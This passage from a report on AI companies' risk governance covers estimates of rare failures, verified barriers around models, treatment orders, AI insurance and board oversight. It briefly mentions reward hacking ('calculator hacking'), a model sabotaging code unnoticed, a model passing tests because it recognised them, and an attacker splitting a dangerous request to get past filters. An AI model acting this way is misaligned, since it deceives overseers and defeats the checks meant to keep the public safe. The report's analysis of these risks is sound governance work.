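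The researchers measure this probability for a modest set of prompts and take the ten highest values. On a suitable scale, the highest values rise roughly in a straight line as the number of prompts grows, so they can extend the line to a much larger number. They tested this method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest value among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

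That would be useful as a warning, but it is far from a guarantee, because a factor of ten either way is large and the forecasts in this part of the study were too low about a third of the time. Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, whereas real traffic may be millions of times larger. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt and that the mix of prompts stays the same, two assumptions that are among the most likely to fail after release.

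A method called importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how researchers alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, collect its answers, and correct for how much less likely the original model was to give them. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples with no failures rule out only rates above 6 in 1,000, which is 60 times higher. Each estimate applies to a single prompt, so someone still has to think of that prompt.

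Eshra and colleagues search for rare failures in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those that produced the worst behaviour, look for similar prompts that produce behaviour at least as bad, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, five stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000. They tried this on ten models with published weights and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

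Eshra and colleagues studied harmless failures, namely answers that were far too long or, in the open models, repetitive. They generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure instead of collecting them from real users. They say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often something will happen in public use. Their estimates changed substantially when they used a different procedure to generate the prompts.

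These methods all get below the 3/*n* limit by adding an assumption, such as that a trend continues or that an altered model fails in the same ways as the original. The assumptions may be reasonable, and a board with a numerical limit should probably want such estimates. But none of the methods can produce an estimate of zero or cover kinds of failure that the grader isn't set up to detect.

### "Possible perfection"

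Littlewood himself gave the best reply to this pessimism. In 2012, he and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed that engineers should judge some software by how likely it is to contain no dangerous faults, rather than by how often it fails. A very simple program can be "possibly perfect" in this sense, and engineers can justify that claim by proof and analysis instead of running the program for years.

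The difference matters because the risk from an ordinary failure rate grows with use, while the chance that a program has a dangerous fault does not. If engineers have good reason to be 99% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, they can be at least 99% sure it will never fail dangerously, whether people use it ten times or a trillion. To reach the same confidence about a trillion uses by testing alone, they would need roughly 300 trillion tests without a dangerous failure.

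Littlewood and Rushby applied this to systems with two parts, either of which can keep the system safe. One part is complicated and certainly has faults, while the other is simple enough that it might have none. They showed that the chance of the whole system failing on a given occasion is at most the chance that the complicated part fails multiplied by the chance that the simple part has a fault. This avoids the problem with redundancy, because whether the simple part has a fault is settled before it is used and doesn't depend on how hard a particular input is.

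An AI system could have the same structure. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden action on 1 use in 10,000, and a small separate program checks every action and blocks the forbidden ones. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the checking program contains a fault, the combined risk is at most 1 in a million per use. At a billion uses a day, there is a 99% chance of no failures ever and a 1% chance of up to 100,000 a day. The average over these two possibilities is at most 1,000 failures a day, and it reflects the engineers' uncertainty about whether the program has a fault.

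The argument is much weaker if attackers can make the model attempt the forbidden action every time. The chance of an attempt then rises from 1 in 10,000 to certainty, and the only protection left is the checker, which the engineers are 99% confident is sound.

Even a proof leaves some doubt, because it may contain an error or the hardware may not match its assumptions. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues call this "the inevitability of uncertainty" in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), and they expect safety cases will always need some expert judgement. So possible perfection also doesn't satisfy a board that accepts no probability of harm, but it provides a much better argument for a very low probability than any test record could.

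### What could engineers prove about an AI system?

Johnson and Butler, writing about aircraft computers in *Design for Validation*, explain that engineers can formally verify a system only if it was designed to be verified, and can analyse its reliability accurately only if it has few interacting parts. A language model is nearly the opposite, because training produces billions of numbers that nobody designed individually. A proof also needs a precise statement of what the system must never do. No one can write one for "never help with a weapon", because the same sentence about a pathogen may help a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

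The systems around the model are more promising. The table lists some claims that engineers might prove or enforce physically, followed by one that they can't.

| Claim | What would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't send data over the internet | Its computer has no network connection | Staff can carry its output outside |
| The model can't run code on company systems without a person's approval | A small permission program that engineers have checked against an exact specification | The person may approve something harmful |
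| A laboratory's ordering system rejects any DNA sequence on a fixed list | A simple program that compares each order with the list | Dangerous sequences that aren't on the list |
| Nobody can run a model that the company has deleted | No copy remains | Forgotten backups and stolen copies |
| The model never helps anyone build a weapon | Nothing yet, because nobody can specify it exactly | Nearly everything |

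These controls work best on what a model can do directly, such as running code or ordering materials, and do much less about the information it gives people. Once someone has an answer from the model, no program controls what they do with it, and a company that blocked all answers would have no product. For the imagined company with the pathogen model, a locked-down computer would prevent the model from ordering DNA by itself, but it would not control what a scientist at one of the vetted laboratories did with memorised instructions.

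The possibility of perfection is therefore more relevant to internal use and to dangerous actions by the model than to misuse by customers. A developer that kept an untested model isolated could make a fairly strong case that perfection was possible, if the barrier was simple and staff didn't keep opening it for convenience. Each connection that makes the model more useful weakens that case.

A board that insists on a zero probability of harm from its own model can therefore meet that standard only by not building the model. Deleting a finished model comes close, but someone has to be sure that no other copies exist.

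### No occurrence: a standard that holds until the first event

A company that tolerates no catastrophes meets its standard until one happens, but its clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. The 3/*n* limit applies to years as well as to tests, so five years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.6 a year. If a company's models caused a catastrophe once a decade on average, it would still have about a 60% chance of getting through five years without one. The record is even weaker evidence about the company's current models, because they are not the ones it ran in the first year.

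A company can learn from a near miss. Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry separates "known" risks, which someone has formally documented, from "unknown" ones, which the organisation didn't expect. Investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn unknown risks into known ones. An AI developer could do the same after an event such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, and halt until it understood what had happened.

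This depends on somebody noticing the events. OpenAI found calculator hacking in its records because the behaviour was fairly common and the model's written reasoning showed it. A model that quietly inserted a flaw into one program in 10 million would leave much less evidence. A company with poor monitoring would also record fewer events than one with good monitoring, so it would appear to meet the standard more easily. A rule of this kind should therefore state how the company will look for the events, as well as what it will do when it finds one.

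### No breach: a standard that a company can meet

A company can meet a no-breach standard even if its model has faults that nobody knows about, because the rules govern the company's own conduct. But the standard doesn't protect against anything the rules don't mention. Suppose the imagined company complies with its rules requiring 10,000 clean tests, a working filter and vetted users. A member of a vetted laboratory then splits a dangerous request into twenty innocent questions and asks them over a month. The attacker gets the instructions even though every safeguard works as specified, and the auditor finds no breach. The same would happen if the model had passed its tests because it recognised that it was being tested.

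Better rules could reduce this gap by covering the quality of the evidence. The board could require staff to state the highest failure rate consistent with their tests, so that "10,000 clean tests" appears in the release file next to "up to 300,000 failures a day". It could refuse to count tests that a detector can easily distinguish from real use. It could order new tests whenever the company connects the model to a new tool. It could also require a verified barrier, separate from the model, around any action the company can specify exactly.

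The board could also compare forecasts with what happens after release, as Williams and colleagues did, and restrict the model if a dangerous behaviour is more than, say, ten times as common as predicted. The calculator-hacking forecast would have failed that test. Calculator hacking is a minor form of dishonesty and wouldn't justify withdrawing a product, but an error of the same size in a weapons or sabotage forecast would mean the company had released a model it didn't understand.

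## Does the order avoid, reduce, share, accept constrain a release?

A board can also tell staff how to deal with each risk they find. One such rule ranks the four standard treatments: avoid the risk if possible, otherwise reduce it, then share it, and accept only what is left. This order sounds strict because acceptance comes last.

COSO and NIST list the treatments without requiring an order, so a company that adopts one is setting its own rule. It then has to decide what allows staff to move from one treatment to the next.

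### Rankings in other fields

Safety engineers rank their options. Ziosi and colleagues describe the three-step method in ISO/IEC Guide 51, under which a designer first tries to make the product inherently safe, then adds guards and protective devices, and only then relies on information for the user. The maker of a garden shredder, for example, would first try to design the machine so that no hand can reach the blade. If that failed, it would add a cover that stops the motor when opened, and finally a warning label. The steps come in this order because features built into a product tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore a label.

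Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give information to the organisations that use the system. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

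Environmental policy has a "mitigation hierarchy" for building projects. The builder should avoid damaging a habitat, minimise the damage it can't avoid, restore what it can, and offset the rest by creating or protecting habitat elsewhere. Under US wetlands rules, regulators help enforce the first step by refusing a permit if a practicable alternative would do less harm. For a project that doesn't need to be near water, such as a housing estate, they presume that such an alternative exists unless the builder clearly shows otherwise.

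| Rule | Order | What allows the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step method | Safe design, protective devices, information for users | Design can't remove the hazard |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Design, controls, information for users | Going further by design isn't technically feasible |
| US wetlands rules | Avoid, minimise, compensate | No practicable alternative does less harm |
| The four treatments as COSO and NIST list them | None | Nothing specified |

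The ranked rules all set conditions for moving down the list, and none includes sharing the financial loss. An offset comes closest, but it is supposed to repair something, and an insurance payment doesn't. Ziosi and colleagues mention a related idea in risk management, that a company may accept one risk if it achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. For example, a developer might say that its model adds some risk of cyberattacks but that it has paid for repairs to widely used software that remove more. That could benefit the public, if someone could verify the calculation.

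The engineers' ranking doesn't apply neatly to AI. Ziosi and colleagues order safeguards similarly, from the training data and the model outward to the system around it. They report some evidence that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning a complex scientific field but works poorly against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. "Unlearning", which tries to remove a dangerous ability after training, usually only suppresses it, and attackers can easily restore it with clever prompts or further training. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven leading companies.

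A developer can't assume that changing the model is more reliable than putting a barrier outside it. For some dangers the barrier is probably more reliable, since a computer without a network connection will keep a model offline however the model behaves.

### Three ways to read the order

If staff must avoid a risk whenever they can, the company will release nothing, because it can always avoid the risk by withholding the model. It will never get to reducing, sharing or accepting a risk. This rule is even stricter than accepting no probability of catastrophe, because it covers every risk on the register, including minor ones such as a model occasionally getting a recipe wrong.

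A test like the one for wetlands would make this reading usable by requiring staff to ask whether something less dangerous could provide the same benefit. If scientists want the imagined pathogen model for vaccine research, last year's model might do, or a small one trained only on protein structures. In that case the company would hold back the new model. But the answer depends heavily on how the company describes the benefit. Several models might help with vaccines, but if the stated purpose is to offer the most capable model on the market, no alternative will be good enough.

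Suppose instead that staff only have to try each treatment before they move to the next. Every risk then ends in acceptance, because the rule sets no condition on the last step. A team can discuss shelving the model and decide against it, add a filter, buy insurance, and accept whatever risk remains, whether it is 1 in a million or 1 in 10. The rule can't stop a release, but it does produce a written record, and a manager who has to write down why the company won't wait may notice that the reason is poor.

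The order constrains a release more if the company may accept a risk only when it is below a stated tolerance. But then the tolerance determines which models can be released. If the board's limit is a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and a model is still at 1 in 500 after every safeguard the engineers can devise, the company can't release it, whatever order staff considered the treatments in. Staff rejected avoidance at the start, but it is now the only treatment left.

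The order still matters for a model below the limit. If a model has an estimated risk of 1 in 2,000 without safeguards, a limit alone would allow its release at once. Under the order, the people who want to release it must first explain why the company shouldn't hold it back and why it shouldn't add a cheap filter that would halve the risk, whereas otherwise a cautious colleague would have to make the case for the filter.

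This is close to the nuclear industry's ALARP principle, but ALARP has a clearer test: the operator can stop when the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A board that adopts the four treatments would benefit from using that test, because otherwise staff will have to guess how hard they must try to reduce a risk before they may accept it.

### A model that can attack software

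The table takes a hypothetical model through the four treatments, using invented figures. The model finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks on them. Its developer plans a general release, including a feature that lets the model probe live systems by itself. The board will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 added chance per year of an attack that does at least $10 billion of damage.

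| Treatment | What the company does | Added chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Releases the model as planned | 20 in 1,000 |
| Avoid | Drops the feature that probes live systems | 12 in 1,000 |
| Reduce, by design | Retrains the model on data with working attack code removed | 10 in 1,000 |
| Reduce, by protection | Filters requests, checks customers' identities and monitors accounts | 4 in 1,000 |
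| Reduce, by warning | Publishes rules against misuse | 4 in 1,000 |
| Reduce, by limiting access | Admits only vetted teams that maintain important software | 0.5 in 1,000 |
| Share | Buys insurance and makes customers liable for damage they cause | 0.5 in 1,000 |
| Accept | A named executive approves access for six months | 0.5 in 1,000 |

Staff could reasonably argue against shelving the model, because defenders can use the same abilities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Mythos model, compared with 258 in all of 2025. If a rival is about to release a similar model, withholding this one could leave the public less safe, because the software's owners would lose their chance to repair it before the rival's release. Avoidance comes first in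 the order on the assumption that a model nobody uses is harmless, which is usually but not always true.

The change to the training data achieves little in this example, which is probably realistic. A model can't recognise the flaws that make attacks possible without understanding how attacks work, so a developer that removed all such knowledge would also lose the defensive benefit. The published rules achieve nothing, because a criminal won't obey them.

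Limiting access is the step that brings the model under the board's limit, and a company could reasonably call it either avoidance or reduction. Staff have to consider it before the engineers build any filters if it counts as avoiding the risk from general release, but can leave it until the filters have fallen short if it counts as reduction. A commercial team will tend to prefer filters, because they let the company keep more of its customers. A policy that starts with "avoid" should therefore say that this includes giving up part of a release, not only all of it.

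A company can also avoid a risk temporarily. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reported in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A delay helps if the company uses it to improve its safeguards or defenders use it to repair their systems. Otherwise, the company faces the same risk a few months later.

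The executive's approval expires after six months because the estimate will go out of date, and staff then have to go through the treatments again.

Buying insurance did not change the estimate. If the company had bought it first and done nothing else, the added chance would still be 20 in 1,000.

### What sharing does to the risk

Insurance and indemnities determine who pays after a disaster, which is why Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer and acceptance from "mitigation". These arrangements can also obscure how much of the loss would go uncompensated.

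Suppose a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $1 billion. A developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million.

| | Society | A company worth $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss at 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Gain from a safeguard that halves the chance | $500 million | $25 million |

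If the safeguard costs $200 million, its benefit to society would be two and a half times its cost, but the company would lose $175 million by adding it. A board that considered only the company's finances would therefore reject the safeguard.

In theory, insurance could close this gap. If the company had to insure against the whole $1 trillion, an insurer that charged exactly its expected loss would set the premium at $1 billion. The safeguard would cut the premium by $500 million, so the company would add it. This is the strongest economic reason to think that sharing a risk might reduce it.

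But the company would need about $350 billion of cover for the safeguard to break even. With a $20 billion policy, the safeguard would save the company $10 million in premiums and reduce its own expected loss by $25 million. Going without the safeguard would still be far cheaper.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Property and casualty insurers in the United States together had about $1.1 trillion of surplus, which has to support all their policies, including those on houses and airliners.

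The largest developers are now worth far more than $50 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. On paper, its shareholders have as much to lose as society does in this example. The victims would be no better off, because shares in a company that had just caused a catastrophe would probably be worth very little. Shareholders would again have less to lose than society in a larger disaster. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion.

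Trout argues that limited assets aren't the main problem for major developers. He worries more about the race for market share and about overconfident founders. A founder who believes the chance of disaster is 1 in a million will see no point in a $200 million safeguard, however much the company stands to lose.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. In the cyber example, customers promise to pay for damage they cause with the model, which helps the developer only if they have the money. A developer can also indemnify its customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed indemnities without a cap. If these protect its customers, as software companies' indemnities usually do, Anthropic has taken on some of their risk.

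Whether insurance can bring a model within the board's risk tolerance depends on what the board limits. Suppose the limit is an expected loss to the company of $10 million, and a model carries an expected loss of $15 million from lawsuits. If the company buys a policy that pays two-thirds of any claim, its expected loss falls to $5 million and the model passes, even though the risk to the public is the same. If the board instead limits the chance of harm to people, insurance can't help the model pass.

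### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

Developers have ordinary business insurance, such as general liability and cyber policies, but few of these policies mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the wording neither includes nor excludes losses from AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. When the wording is ambiguous, US courts tend to side with the policyholder, so insurers may have to pay for losses they never priced.

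Insurance does little for the worst cases. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failure. If attackers used the imagined cyber model to shut down a power grid, the developer's insurers would very likely refuse to pay.

Insurers have also been trying to remove the silent cover. They asked for new wording, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for the US industry, provided optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains what they remove from a general liability policy. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower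 one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and another applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or completed work.

Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use the forms. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of 2026. Trout and colleagues report that regulators had approved over 80% of such forms. These counts overstate how much cover has disappeared, since a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, says it adopts the standard forms automatically.

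Brokers dislike the trend. The head of Marsh's brokerage told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said that Marsh would advise clients to use other insurers if one insisted on it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) raises the economic objection. Slower adoption would not necessarily make AI safer, because these exclusions mostly burden ordinary businesses that use AI at work and do nothing to deter someone who wants a model's help with a weapon.

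A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is 0.005% of a $1 trillion loss. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, said that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Insurance policies for AI can have large gaps too. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read literally, the black-box exclusion could apply to every large language model.

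Anthropic similarly warns investors in its prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers reports that insurance didn't fully cover even Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss well short of catastrophe.

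OpenAI has discussed setting up a "captive", an insurance company that it would own, according to the press report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. OpenAI said it had insurance in place and no captive at present. A captive can be a sensible way to save for future claims, but unless it buys cover from outsiders, it does not count as "sharing" under the treatment order, because the company would still be paying claims with its own money.

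### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power also had a worst case too large for private insurers. Trout and colleagues describe how the US Price-Anderson Act handles it. Traditional insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a disaster, all the nuclear operators then pay collectively, up to about $13 billion, and the government backstops anything larger.

The collective payment gives each operator a reason to care about safety at plants it doesn't own, because an accident at any of them could cost it money. AI developers have no such arrangement. If one caused a disaster, its rivals might lose customers and face new regulation, but they wouldn't have to compensate the victims. A shared fund would at least add a direct financial liability to each developer's interest in the industry's reputation.

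Nuclear operators also insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout and colleagues say it has been important to the industry's self-regulation and would like a similar insurer for frontier AI. A mutual could pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund, and its members would have a strong interest in checking on each other.

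It may not work as well for AI. Nuclear Electric mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of outages, so a careless member is likely to be among the first harmed by its own mistakes. A developer whose model helps with a distant attack may suffer no direct damage. Developers also compete more fiercely than most power stations, and they may not want a rival's inspectors to see how an unreleased model works.

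The amounts are also small for the purpose. The first two layers of the nuclear scheme total about $13.5 billion, or 1.4% of the $1 trillion loss in the example. The public would bear most of the rest, either through the government or by going without compensation.

The nuclear scheme was also meant to get plants built, because utilities had refused to invest until insurance limited their possible losses. A similar scheme for AI might therefore make developers more willing to release dangerous models. Whether that is a good trade depends on the safety measures they must accept in return for the insurance.

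### Could insurers enforce safety?

Insurers have made other technologies safer. In 1894, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which had become a new fire hazard. Retailers and building codes later relied on its standards. Trout and colleagues give a more recent example, a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. Underwriters Laboratories introduced a standard for the device in 1996, and the national electrical code required the device from 1999. House fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements probably contributed to the decline.

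Insurance can also make people more careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout weighs this "moral hazard" against an insurer's ability to charge risky customers more, make them pay part of every loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. Insurance reduces harm overall only when these measures prevent more harm than the added carelessness causes.

He expects insurance to help most when it covers catastrophes that hurt people outside the market. When a product fails its users, they complain or go elsewhere, so the seller already has a reason to fix it. But an attack that a model made possible may kill people who were never customers.

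Small policies, however, give insurers little reason to think about catastrophes. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount whether a model does $50 million of damage or $1 trillion. Suppose the chance of a routine failure that costs $50 million is 1 in 20, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The insurer expects to pay $2.5 million for the routine failure and $50,000 for the catastrophe. A rational insurer would have its inspectors look for routine failures and mostly ignore catastrophes.

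Trout proposes requiring major developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, through one specialised insurer or, preferably, a mutual. He would bar them from relying solely on captives. With a single insurer, no competitor could offer cheaper, laxer policies. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires it, so he is mainly arguing for new law.

The record of cyber insurance is less encouraging. Insurers and their customers sometimes spent money on lawyers instead of safety engineers, and they hid what they learned about an incident in case it became evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues see no reason to expect AI to be different without disclosure rules. They also admit that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, and that models change too fast for insurers to set prices from past claims, as they usually do. They would have insurers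 use performance tests and attempted attacks instead, but insurers would then face the same difficulties with testing as developers.

Both works deserve some caution because Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for AI agents and would benefit if insurers relied on such a standard. He discloses this, and the 2026 work has dozens of other contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, though they don't all endorse every claim in it.

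David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, has suggested putting personal pressure on executives through directors-and-officers insurance, which companies buy to protect their leaders from having to pay claims themselves. He said an insurer could in some circumstances refuse that cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under a voluntary industry agreement. Executives at risk of losing cover would probably read safety reports more carefully, but they would also have a reason to discourage staff from writing them.

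For a board that uses the four treatments, trying to buy insurance may be the most useful part of sharing. The company has to show its evidence to an insurer that will lose money if the evidence is wrong, and the board can ask what the insurer charged and which harms it refused to cover. A refusal is ambiguous because insurers turn down some risks only for lack of capital. If the insurer offers a lower premium in return for better monitoring, the monitoring belongs under "reduce", and staff can lower the risk estimate if they show that the monitoring works.

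## Can a board make its risk tolerance hold?

Directors usually meet only a few times a year, while managers run the tests, write the risk estimates and choose the launch date. For the board's tolerance to hold, the directors need the power to stop a release and enough information to know when they should. They also have to be willing to overrule the people who run the company.

### OpenAI's chain of decisions

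OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model but can only make recommendations. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes every final decision on release and accepts any residual risk. Management appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Management can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

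An executive with a strong interest in a launch therefore decides how much risk is acceptable and chooses the advisers. Many companies work this way, but it means that only the board can hold management to a limit from inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's board enforces its risk tolerance mainly through its Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman sat on the first committee in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI then replaced it with an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. It says the new committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

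In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The original nonprofit kept control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, each set conditions for not objecting. The conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI. They give the committee nearly the same position:

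- It belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair can't be a director of the company.
- The chair may attend every company board meeting and receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive.
- It can demand safeguards or halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

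The committee could therefore apply a stricter tolerance than management does, but these conditions don't require it to have its own, and neither attorney general named a level of risk. Even under the mission-only rule, a director could still count a model's medical uses in favour of releasing it, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

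The California memorandum also promises a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If this means every major release needs the committee's approval, it is probably the strongest board power at any leading developer. OpenAI's own documents describe a weaker power. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can see the process and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. In its November 2026 account of its safety reviews, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The difference would matter most for a routine launch that nobody on the committee has studied closely. Such a launch would go ahead by default if the committee could only object, but not if its approval were required.

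The explicit power to halt is also limited to releases, so it doesn't cover training runs. The approval right might extend to training, since the committee oversees development too, but the memorandum doesn't say so directly. The breach of Hugging Face happened during testing, before there was a release to halt.

The committee is less separate from the company than its place in the nonprofit suggests. Only two directors, including the chair, must serve only on the nonprofit's board, so the committee's other members may also be directors of the company. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their duties, which the company's chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

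Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. OpenAI has since withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but its head of safety systems announced that decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, so it is poor evidence of whether the committee would overrule management. A veto can also work without being used if managers drop plans they expect the committee to refuse, and outsiders would never hear about those plans.

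The attorneys general can enforce the conditions. OpenAI must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the memorandum. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of the restructuring, quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth before safety. But even a successful action to enforce the 2025 conditions would protect only the committee's powers, because the conditions don't specify how much risk the committee should accept.

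### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company but can elect a majority of its directors. The trust doesn't vote on releases. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, then shared the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before release.

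To stop a release they disagreed with, Anthropic's trustees would have to elect different directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. By that time the model would already have been released. The trust is better suited to keeping people who care about safety on the board over several years. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic included in case the trust itself went wrong.

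Anthropic's experience also shows that a board can change its own rules. The 2025 policy required the board to approve any amendment after consulting the trust, so the directors presumably agreed in 2026 to drop the commitment to pause unilaterally. They may have had good reasons, but a tolerance that the board can relax by an ordinary vote constrains management much more than it constrains the board.

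Much less is public about the other three. Alphabet and Meta have board committees that oversee risk in general, but neither has published a rule requiring directors to approve a frontier model. xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | What the board can do about a model | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
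| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | A committee can halt the release; the board can reverse the decision | The nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, under the 2025 policy | It receives the decision and the evidence beforehand | The trust can choose a majority |
| Google | Management, with advice from internal safety councils | No specific published power | Shareholders; the two founders hold about half the votes |
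| Meta | Senior managers | No specific published power | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Little is public | No specific published power | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk has voting control |

Any board can in principle stop a release, because company law puts the directors in charge of the business. At Meta, however, Zuckerberg is chief executive and also controls the shareholder vote, so a director who overruled him could be voted out at the next annual meeting. A formal risk tolerance does little to constrain a chief executive with that much control unless he wants to follow it.

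### The duty to oversee

Directors also have legal duties, and Delaware's law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware companies. (SpaceX moved to Texas in 2024.) In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. The state's Supreme Court later said that directors fail in this duty if they set up no such system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore its reports.

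*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to safety. Listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell had killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, set no regular time to discuss it, and did not require managers to report on it, although managers had seen positive listeria tests for years. The company argued that it had followed government food rules and that managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It said that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the directors had to make an effort to monitor it themselves.

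A frontier AI developer's board that never asked whether the company's main product could help someone make a weapon would look a lot like Blue Bell's board.

The duty does not require any particular risk tolerance, though. Two boards could receive the same monthly safety reports, and one could approve a model with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe while the other refuses anything above 1 in a million. Both have a monitoring system and have used it. Delaware judges ask whether directors tried to inform themselves and acted in good faith, and they avoid second-guessing how much business risk a board takes. For roughly this reason, a court in 2009 dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgage losses.

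The duty is also much stronger where a company breaks the law, and releasing a risky AI model is often lawful. After hackers got into SolarWinds, a software company, shareholders sued its directors for poor oversight of cybersecurity. In 2022 the court accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company but dismissed the case, partly because the directors had not allowed the company to break any law.

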